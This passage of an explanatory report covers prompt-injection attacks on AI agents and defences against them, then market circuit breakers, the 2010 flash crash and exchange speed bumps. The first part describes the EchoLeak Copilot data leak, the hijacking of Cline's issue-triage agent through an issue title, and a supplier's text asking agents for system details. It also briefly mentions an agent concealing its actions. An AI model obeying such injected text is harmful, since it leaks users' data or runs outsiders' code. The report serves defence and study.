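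He and colleagues tested that assumption in November 2026. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model called Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on.

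They did the same with a second model, Llama-8B, and trained each model in two ways: reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and imitation, in which the agent copies the actions it would have taken on clean data. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three new attacks hijacked.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
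|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

In three of the four comparisons, training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B on all of them. So even the copy with 19 failures was harder to hijack than an untrained one, though easier than the copy trained on fewer attacks.

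He and colleagues think the attack programs keep reusing a few tricks. Once a program finds a trick that works, it earns the same reward for repeating it on the next task as for discovering a new one. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so a program can satisfy the measure by rephrasing the same trick. The agent then learns to resist thousands of versions of that trick.

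To check this, the researchers had a language model label the technique behind each successful attack, then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques collected so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run. The researchers' own program, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique, reached about 0.60.

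The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that more attacks can do harm is weak. For Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size, with 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so those comparisons reveal little about the effect of quantity. Only the Qwen3-4B comparisons involve a large difference in size, and their results conflict. If the results of 11 and 19 came from separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The two collections also came from different programs, so they differed in more than size.

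Agents can also become safer by completing fewer tasks. Imitation training gave low hijacking rates, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to about 16%. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-4B copy with 11 failures completed 54.64% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.82% for the copy with 19 failures. The copy with 11 may have failed less often partly because it completed fewer tasks.

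Better training can still make these attacks much less successful. After PIPETTE's training, attackers that kept revising their text over about 250 attempts hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. Zorz reports that the hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. *SecPO* (2026) describes a different training method that held the strongest of three adaptive attacks to a 13.3% success rate, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Both results come from the people who designed the defences, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such figures can change when someone else attacks.

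### EchoLeak and other researchers' demonstrations

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. The security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents, then put confidential information in a web address. The employee's software opened that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

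Copilot could use the email's content before anyone had seen it, because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, about four months after the report, and it became public in June. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed before January. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is an example of a possible attack with no known victims.

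Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four similar demonstrations published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email and calendar by faking a click. This happened silently if the user had switched on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. The attack used a false signal that the user had requested something, so training a model to distrust text in web pages would not have prevented it.

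### Cline's automated issue handling

Cline is a coding agent whose developers work publicly on the website GitHub, where anyone can file an issue, meaning a bug report or a request. On 21 December 2025, the developers began using an AI agent to read and sort new issues, and that agent could also run commands on the project's own systems.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in an issue's title could make this agent run an outsider's code. An attacker could then reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions of its software. Nobody at Cline had to read the issue before the agent acted on it, because the agent was meant to save people from reading every issue.

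Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after getting no useful response. Cline removed the automated handling the same day, after the flaw had been open for 50 days, but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers.

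That version was available for about eight hours, and people or automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source program, so the damage was probably much smaller than if the software had been built to steal data. Still, the people who received it had a powerful agent on their computers without having chosen to install it.

Khan believes that someone else found his test of the attack and used it against Cline. If so, an injected instruction was the first step in an attack with real victims. These were users of the software, who had no contact with the hijacked agent. The attack reached them as hazardous data, and checking who had published it would not have exposed the attack, because the attacker used Cline's own credential.

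The bad release was available for eight hours, but the weakness that probably made it possible had been open for seven weeks, and its effects lasted another week after the fix.

### Instructions from a legitimate supplier

Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, sent instructions to its customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had been using the company's official command-line tool through an agent for about an hour when requests began to fail. Some responses contained a long text addressed to the agent, with a request for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

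The developer provided none of this, and there is no evidence that any agent did. But no person had to approve the text before it reached the agent, and a more obedient agent could have answered before its owner noticed. On 2 December 2026 the company described the text as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. That was only days after the developer's first failed requests, but the company has not said when it began sending them or whether it received any data.

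The case is hard to call an attack, since the company gave a security reason and was dealing with its own customers. But the agent's situation was the same as in an attack, because someone other than the user had used the text to ask for information that the task did not require.

The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address, so checking where the instructions came from would not have helped. As The Hacker News points out, the valid certificate did not make the instructions safe to follow.

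The cause remains unclear. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the text with a single request, and another forum user could not reproduce it.

### Counting hidden instructions on the web

Individual cases can't show how common injected instructions are. Google tried to measure this in *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post on its security blog. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of known attacks. A language model then sorted the matches by apparent purpose, and people checked the results.

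Many of the instructions they found were not meant to hurt anyone. Some were jokes, some offered guidance to AI systems, and others tried to promote a business or keep AI systems away from a site. A smaller group was malicious and included attempts to steal data or delete files. This group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google judged most of these attempts to be unsophisticated.

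An increase of 32% means little without the starting number, since it could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The search could find only attacks that resembled known ones. Nasr and colleagues' best attacks often looked like routine text, so the most effective instructions may also be the hardest to count. The archive also leaves out internal company documents, most social media and private email, which is how EchoLeak would have arrived.

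The count's main limitation is that it covers only attempts. It doesn't show whether an agent opened any of these pages, whether it obeyed the instructions or whether anyone lost something as a result. Malicious pages do no harm if no agent reads them, but a single issue title was apparently enough to cause harm at Cline. Measuring harm would require records from the agents themselves, and an agent that conceals what it did may leave its owner with nothing to report.

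### Separating reading from acting

Training and detectors are both meant to make a model less likely to obey hidden instructions. Another approach is to accept that the model may obey them and limit what it can do as a result. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL that takes this approach.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. An ordinary agent would read the meeting notes and then decide what to do, so an instruction hidden in the notes could redirect it. CaMeL divides the work into four steps.

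1. A first language model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. A second language model reads the notes and returns only the address and the document's name. It has no tools, so it can't send or fetch anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who is allowed to see it.
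4. Before each action, the software checks that record against rules set in advance. One rule might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

A hidden instruction in the notes can still mislead the second model, but it can't add a step to the program that the first model has already written. At worst, it can make the second model return false data, such as the attacker's address in place of Bob's. CaMeL needs the last two steps because, without them, the agent would follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

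In the updated version of their study, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also processed almost three times as much text as the undefended system, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

Some of these task failures are hard to avoid because the first model has to write its program before the data is read. It therefore struggles with a request such as "do whatever this email asks". Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will interrupt the user constantly. These drawbacks may be small for a narrow job. An agent that sorts issues, like Cline's, only has to return a label, which it could do without being able to run commands.

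CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reads. An attacker could still make the second model produce a misleading summary, and a user who believed it might make a bad decision. CaMeL also wouldn't stop a trading agent from selling because of a made-up report of an arrest, since the sale would follow the original plan and break no rule.

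## Trading halts and what they achieve

Exchanges pause trading after sharp price moves, whatever caused them, so a halt may interrupt an agent that is selling because of an invented report. Regulators and exchanges wrote the current US rules largely in response to the crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered in about 20 minutes, although no news explained the fall.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

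The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index and trades electronically on an exchange in Chicago. Its price usually moves slightly before the prices of the shares in the index. Later that year, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint account of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

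Prices had been falling all day, and buyers had become scarcer. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a further fall. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

At first, there were enough buyers among fast trading firms, investors who wanted the contracts, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought contracts in Chicago and sold the equivalent shares in New York, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. The fast firms did not want to keep their contracts, so they soon resold them, often to one another. The staff report describes them passing the same contracts back and forth.

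That trading made the program sell faster, because its target depended on volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its sales target would be 9,000 a minute. If fast firms traded another 100,000 among themselves in that minute, the target would rise to 18,000, even though no new buyers wanted to own the contracts.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes.

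At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed for cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The safeguard pauses trading when these orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, about half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading then restarts at a single price set by auction.

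When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The pause covered only one exchange, and some of the strangest prices came after it, in the shares of individual companies. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders, including stop orders that the falling prices had triggered.

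### Whether one order caused it

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, raised the main objection. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. It also described the sale as genuine hedging in response to worsening economic news.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A program built to make up 9% of volume will come close to 9% however much damage it does, and much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A more useful comparison is between the size of the sale and the amount that other traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every trade and account, found that the combined net holdings of the firms acting as go-betweens never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold almost six times that number before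 the pause.

The same records show that both the fastest firms and the slower market makers were adding to their holdings as prices fell, which complicates the idea that fast traders fled. The fastest firms' trades had the same relationship to the price as on the three previous days, but for the slower market makers that relationship changed. The evidence fits the simpler explanation that these firms bought as much as they normally would and the sale was far too big for them.

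Nanex, a market research firm, argued that Waddell & Reed's program never placed orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the company's trading records and found that half of its orders did. Their study, *The Flash Crash*, also offers a different explanation for the lack of buyers. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market with buyers in others, and if they stop, the seller meets only local buyers (Menkveld, 2017). INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since some other problem could have caused both.

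In 2015 US authorities blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for part of the crash. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders he never meant to carry out, to push prices down. In a third study titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) considered it highly unlikely that these orders had caused the crash. Orders so far from the current price had almost no relationship with later price changes. The study's simulation supported the staff report's explanation, in which a large, badly designed sale hit the market when traders were already nervous.

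Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the five-second pause had caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public feed later and later, so anyone watching that feed saw old prices that looked current. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the feed began to label these trades as late. Prices started to recover immediately. Buyers may therefore have returned because of the pause, because they could now see which prices were old, or for both reasons. Aldrich and colleagues called their analysis preliminary, but it weakens the best-known example of a halt that worked.

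### The current US rules

US exchanges have two main kinds of automatic halt. One stops trading across the whole stock market, and the other stops trading in a single security. A group of exchanges, advised by large trading and investment firms, reviewed the market-wide rules that took effect after the flash crash. Its 2021 *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* recommended keeping them.

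| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Rest of the day |
| Single security | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each occur only once a day. After the 15-minute halt, trading in each stock restarts with an auction, which can take several more minutes.

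The single-security rule is called limit up-limit down. For each share, the exchanges set a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. They don't allow trades outside the band. If trading doesn't return to normal within 15 seconds, the five-minute pause begins.

Because the band moves with the price, this rule responds to how fast the price changes. A share that loses 1% every five minutes could fall a long way without leaving its band. The market-wide rule compares the index with the previous day's close, so it treats slow and fast falls alike, but it doesn't apply to rises.

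Halts used to be longer. After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6% in a day, exchanges agreed to halt trading for one hour if the index fell by 250 points and for two hours if it fell by 400. In 1996 they halved these times, explaining that better technology let exchanges and brokers deal with large imbalances between buy and sell orders more quickly. That is a good reason to shorten a halt meant for sorting out orders, but people had not become any quicker at checking whether news was true.

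### More than a thousand pauses in one morning

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower, and the limit up-limit down rule triggered more than 1,000 trading pauses in individual securities. *Recent market volatility draws SEC scrutiny of ETFs* (InvestmentNews, 2015) describes these as halts in more than 1,000 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), but the number of different funds was probably smaller because one fund could be paused several times.

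An ETF holds a collection of shares or other assets, and investors can trade the fund itself like a share. Arbitrage normally keeps its price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund becomes too cheap, trading firms buy it and sell the shares it holds. To do this safely, they need to know what those shares are worth and be able to trade them. A pause in trading the shares prevents both, and a pause in trading the fund stops anyone from buying it while it is cheap.

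Something like this seems to have happened on 24 August. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that many of the paused securities were exchange-traded products and that some had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*). The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the limits also restricted how quickly funds could rebound, which led to further volatility and delays.

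The exchanges also had to decide how to restart trading. NYSE Arca limited how far a reopening price could be from earlier prices. Its auctions produced more consistent prices than those of other exchanges but left many orders unfilled. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and another exchange could extend their auctions if the price was outside the limit. The MWCB Working Group found that funds on these two exchanges were less likely to be halted again soon after reopening. Funds on the other exchanges may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a halt's effect depends partly on how trading restarts.

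Halting securities separately can do harm when their prices depend on one another. In the 2008 United case, investors also sold shares of four other airlines, and under today's rules trading in each could have paused and restarted at a different time.

### Selling before the doors close

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall halted trading temporarily, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered it on 4 January, its first day of use, and again on 7 January, after which the authorities abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts had failed to calm the market and had made prices take longer to absorb information.

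The US had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, the first time its own market-wide rule halted trading. The Dow fell by 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped at 2:36 pm. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and the market closed early. Regulators and exchanges later decided that the thresholds were too low. The MWCB Working Group also mentions the view that setting the thresholds so close together had added to the selling after the first halt.

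If traders rush to sell because they expect a halt, the halt becomes more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose selling immediately costs an investor an extra 0.2% because the market is thin, and being unable to sell during a halt would cost an average of 2%. Waiting is then worse if the chance of a halt, $h$, satisfies

$$h \times 2\% > 0.2\%$$

so the investor sells once a halt is more than 10% likely. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises $h$ for everyone else. An investor who had planned to wait until the chance was 15% may now sell too.

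*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how borrowing can push prices down before a trading halt begins. The more optimistic investors in the model borrow money to buy extra shares. Because they couldn't reduce that risk during a halt, they have to sell shares and repay their loans before it begins. The remaining investors are more pessimistic and will buy those shares only at a lower price. Traders anticipate this, so the price falls towards that lower level as the market approaches the threshold for a halt.

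In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that the breaker tends to lower share prices even before it trips. These effects don't require panic, because every investor in the model responds sensibly to the rule.

Tests of the magnet effect have had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues report that their own analysis of market data supports the model. In 2016 a committee advising the SEC pointed to evidence that selling in China had intensified as prices approached the 7% limit, and suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%. The MWCB Working Group rejected that advice after studying March 2020. It noted that the S&P 500 had fallen 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%. On the four days when the index fell 7%, it kept falling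 after the halt but did not reach 13%. The group concluded that neither threshold had pulled prices toward it.

This is a weak test because the magnet effect is about how traders behave just before a halt, and prices that settled between 7% and 13% down afterwards are little evidence of that. The fall on 11 March is more relevant, but it is a single day. On 16 March the index's fall reached 12.18%, less than one percentage point from the second threshold, but nobody can tell from that number alone whether fear of another halt added to the selling.

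A better test would compare market falls near a threshold with equally severe falls when no halt was close, but the S&P 500 fell at least 7% below the previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021. The Chinese evidence comes from only two days of trading in a market dominated by individual investors, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two US levels. A magnet effect in China is plausible, but the evidence for it doesn't show that the present US thresholds have one.

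### March 2020

As the coronavirus pandemic spread, the S&P 500 triggered a level 1 halt on four days in March 2020. These were the first market-wide halts since 1997.

| Date | Start of halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | -8.01% | -7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | -9.58% | -9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | -12.18% | -12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | -9.83% | -5.2% |

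A halt is meant to let buyers and sellers find each other again, even at a lower price. Prices fell further after every halt, but the pandemic was real and the shares may have been worth less, so the further falls don't show that the halts failed.

By that standard, the halts seem to have gone reasonably well. The MWCB Working Group found that second-to-second movements in quoted share prices were unusually large before the halts and soon settled to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January.

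The group decided that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. A study of the four halts by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, reached a similar conclusion. According to DerivSource, the study found that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed.

Both studies come from organisations with an interest in the rules, and neither can easily show what would have happened without a halt. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, when prices are normally most erratic, so the market would probably have become calmer by mid-morning anyway. The halt on 18 March is a better test because it came hours into the trading day. The index fell almost three more percentage points after trading resumed, then recovered much of its loss before the close. Because the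 recovery came later in the day, it is hard to tell how much the halt contributed to it.

Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it had been necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". If investors need to trade because the economy has changed, a halt delays them without correcting any mistake. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes a case where a halt can help more, a market run, in which investors sell because they fear that others will sell first, much as depositors rush to withdraw money from a bank. The paper still calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

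Trading pauses in individual securities also became common that month. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28% of shares listed on the two main US exchanges had at least one in March, compared with 1.4% in January. After the market-wide halts ended, prices generally reached the upper edge of their bands more often than the lower edge, so the rule was often slowing a recovery, as it had in August 2015.

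The 2020 halts also covered more markets than the 2010 pause had, though some markets still relied on people to stop trading. The stock exchanges stopped automatically, but the Chicago futures exchange stopped its contracts by hand about one minute later, after its staff heard the announcement on a conference call. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded in that minute, when a fast program could have sold futures while stocks were halted. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that were publicly reported after the halts began.

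After a review, the futures exchange agreed to reopen five minutes before the stock market after any later halt, so that futures prices could help investors decide what shares were worth. During those five minutes, anyone able to trade futures could act while shareholders waited.

### A halt reacts to the price

None of these rules depends on whether the news behind a price move is true. The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 made the market fall about 1%, a loss of $200 billion. A market-wide halt requires a 7% fall, which would have been a loss of roughly $1.4 trillion. The false tariff headline of 2025 moved prices more, but upward, and the market-wide rule covers only falls.

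All four market-wide halts of 2020, by contrast, came when traders were reacting to a real crisis. The rule was designed to deal with a shortage of buyers, not to catch false reports, and it did not halt trading during the best-known hoax. An attacker who can profit from a 1% move has no reason to cause a 7% one, and agents that sold in smaller amounts on a false report might never move the price enough to trigger a halt.

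False news about a single company is more likely to set off a halt, because one company's shares can move 5% or 10% much more easily than the whole market. Under today's rules, trading in United's shares would have paused long before they lost 76%. The pause would still have depended on the speed of the fall, and a forger could cause a slower fall by choosing a less dramatic story.

The halts that exchanges order when a company has news pending are different, because a person uses information to decide to stop trading. They work best when the exchange can contact the company. No company could have requested one over a rumour about the White House.

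The length of these pauses also matters. The third column below uses the earlier assumption that half of all false reports come to light within ten minutes.

| Pause | Length | Share of false reports exposed during it |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 2010 | 5 seconds | 0.6% |
| Single security | 5 minutes | 29% |
| Market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | 15 minutes | 65% |
| Nasdaq's halt in United, 2008 | About 83 minutes | More than 99% |

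A person can't read an article in five seconds, let alone check it. The 2010 pause mainly gave time to send new orders to other programs and to any traders who were already watching and had made up their minds. That can help when the problem is a lack of buyers. But if many AI agents have accepted the same false report, they will still be relying on it when the pause ends.

A five-minute halt gives a person time to open the article, check its date and find the source of the claim. That might have been enough for the United story, which gave a share price of 97 cents. A market news site raised doubts about the tariff headline within three minutes of the first post on X. Getting a denial is harder than finding a reason for doubt. The denials took about 20 minutes in both cases, so even a 15-minute halt could have ended too soon.

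A 15-minute halt is long enough for a review if someone is available to do it and can stop the agent. Exchanges generally accept new orders and cancellations during a halt. On 18 March 2020, the exchange operator Cboe told customers that three of its exchanges would do so for every share while trading was stopped. An owner who discovered that a report was false could therefore cancel an agent's waiting orders before the reopening auction, but not the trades it had already made. Without a review, the agent could keep adding orders during the halt.

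## Enforced delays in trading and in software updates

An enforced delay applies to every order or every new software release, whether or not anything looks wrong, whereas a trading halt begins after prices have moved. Some stock exchanges hold orders back for a fraction of a millisecond to keep traders with the fastest computers from beating others to a trade. Some software developers don't install a new release until it is a week old, so that others have time to find out whether it is safe.

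### Why three milliseconds were worth $300 million

In 2010 the company Spread Networks spent $300 million on a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable was valuable even though no company's prospects change in three milliseconds. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute this value to exchanges processing orders one at a time, as they arrive. Even when every firm sees the same news at the same instant, one firm's order arrives first.

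In their model, when public news changes a share's value, a market maker sends a message to cancel its old prices, while other firms send orders to trade at them. Economists call trading at these old prices sniping. If there are $N$ equally fast firms, including the market maker, the market maker loses the race with probability $(N-1)/N$. With ten firms, it loses 90% of the time.

The market maker has to recover these losses from ordinary investors through the spread $s$, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, gives the condition that determines the spread:

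$$\lambda_I \cdot \frac{s}{2} = \lambda_J \cdot \Pr\!\left(J > \frac{s}{2}\right) \cdot E\!\left[J - \frac{s}{2} \,\Big|\, J > \frac{s}{2}\right]$$

The left side is the amount investors pay each hour, since $\lambda_I$ of them arrive and each pays half the spread. The right side is the total profit available from sniping. The share's value jumps $\lambda_J$ times an hour by an amount $J$, and sniping is profitable only if $J$ exceeds half the spread.

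Suppose 90 investors an hour each trade one share, and the share's value jumps by 10 cents ten times an hour. Half the spread then has to be one cent, so that the 90 cents an hour investors pay equals the total prize from the ten jumps, at 9 cents each. With ten firms, the market maker collects 90 cents an hour and loses 81, which leaves 9. Each of the other nine firms wins one race an hour on average and also makes 9 cents, so no firm would gain by changing roles.

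Without sniping, competition between market makers would reduce the spread in this simplified market to zero. Instead, investors pay 90 cents an hour, and firms are willing to spend up to that amount on faster equipment. If they all buy the same faster cable, they spend the money without improving their chances in the race.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together in an auction at a single price.

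Suppose a market maker is offering one share at $50.01 when news raises the share's value from $50.00 to $50.10. On today's exchanges, the fastest firm buys it for $50.01 and gains 9 cents. In a batch auction, several firms may want the share, but being first doesn't help, so they compete on price. A bid of $50.02 beats one of $50.01, and the bidding continues until the price is close to $50.10. The market maker therefore loses almost nothing.

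Usually the market maker would also have time to cancel its offer before the auction. A rival that is 0.1 milliseconds faster would have an advantage only when the news arrives within a 0.1-millisecond window at the very end of the 100-millisecond period. It would therefore benefit from about one jump in a thousand, and even then it would have to outbid other fast firms.

### Counting the races in London

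Ordinary market data can't show how often these races happen, because they omit orders that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large UK companies over nine weeks in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which showed who had lost each race.

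"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found 537 races a day between traders, or about one a minute, for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's, but small random variations in the exchange's computers let it through first.

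About 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume took place in races. The average race was worth only about £2, and in around a fifth of them the winner lost money within a second. But with 537 races a day for each of 100 shares, the total comes to roughly £27 million over a year of 250 trading days. Six firms won 82% of the races.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The $5 billion is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, and the 17% is a calculation, since London did not try batch auctions. The count of races also depends on how close together two messages must be to qualify, and with a window of up to three milliseconds, races make up 44% of FTSE 100 volume. Budish helped to design both the proposed remedy and this measurement, but the failed messages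 are direct evidence that the races happen.

### IEX and its 38 miles of fibre

The US exchange IEX made a smaller change than switching to batch auctions. It sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays the order by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond.

The delay protects a market maker only because IEX's software follows prices on other exchanges and can reprice or cancel old offers while incoming orders wait. The delay alone would not help, since the market maker's own messages go through the same coil. Suppose a share's price rises on another exchange, and a signal takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX. The software receives the new price at about the same time as a sniper's order arrives, but the order then spends 350 microseconds in the coil, which gives the software time to update the old offer.

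Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026). In this ruling of 29 May 2026, a US appeals court upheld the SEC's approval of a similar system for IEX's new options market. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trader, had argued that the system would discriminate unfairly and burden competition. IEX planned to open the market in October 2026, according to an SEC notice.

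*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) studies IEX's move to become a full exchange in 2016, when it added shares in alphabetical order. A company's place in the alphabet has little to do with its prospects, so Hu could compare shares that had moved to the new system with those that had not. Trading costs fell on average, and fell more for shares that had previously traded heavily on IEX. Traders also lost less to better-informed counterparties, as the theory of sniping predicts.

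The delay may not have caused all of this. IEX's status changed along with its trading system, and Hu thinks the results may partly reflect a lower risk for large orders that trade on several exchanges at once. The evidence on how well prices absorbed new information was mixed.

### Alpha's exemption

The Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a speed bump on 21 September 2015 that delayed most orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Traders could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee and posting offers of at least a minimum size.

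Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges, including Alpha, each have 1,000 on offer at the same price. The fund's software sends an order to each exchange. Two orders trade immediately, while the third is delayed at Alpha. A fast trader whose offer on Alpha is exempt from the delay sees the first two trades, guesses that someone is buying a large number of shares, and withdraws the offer before the third order gets through. The fund then has to buy the last 1,000 shares at a higher price.

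*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast traders did withdraw offers in this way. The paper compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with almost the same fees but no speed bump. Fast traders with standing offers made over a cent more per share on Alpha than on CX-2, by one measure of profit, while slower ones did worse on Alpha. The two exchanges differed only when exempt offers were present. Market makers elsewhere were left with more risky orders and widened their spreads, so trading became more expensive across the Canadian market.

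In *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018) used confidential regulatory data and found no material change in market-wide trading costs, compared with either earlier costs or similar US shares. Trades became about 5% larger. The researchers argue that they could tell more reliably which orders came from small investors because their data identified individual trading desks. But they found that institutions that used Alpha heavily paid slightly more by some measures, in return for larger trades and a better chance of completing them.

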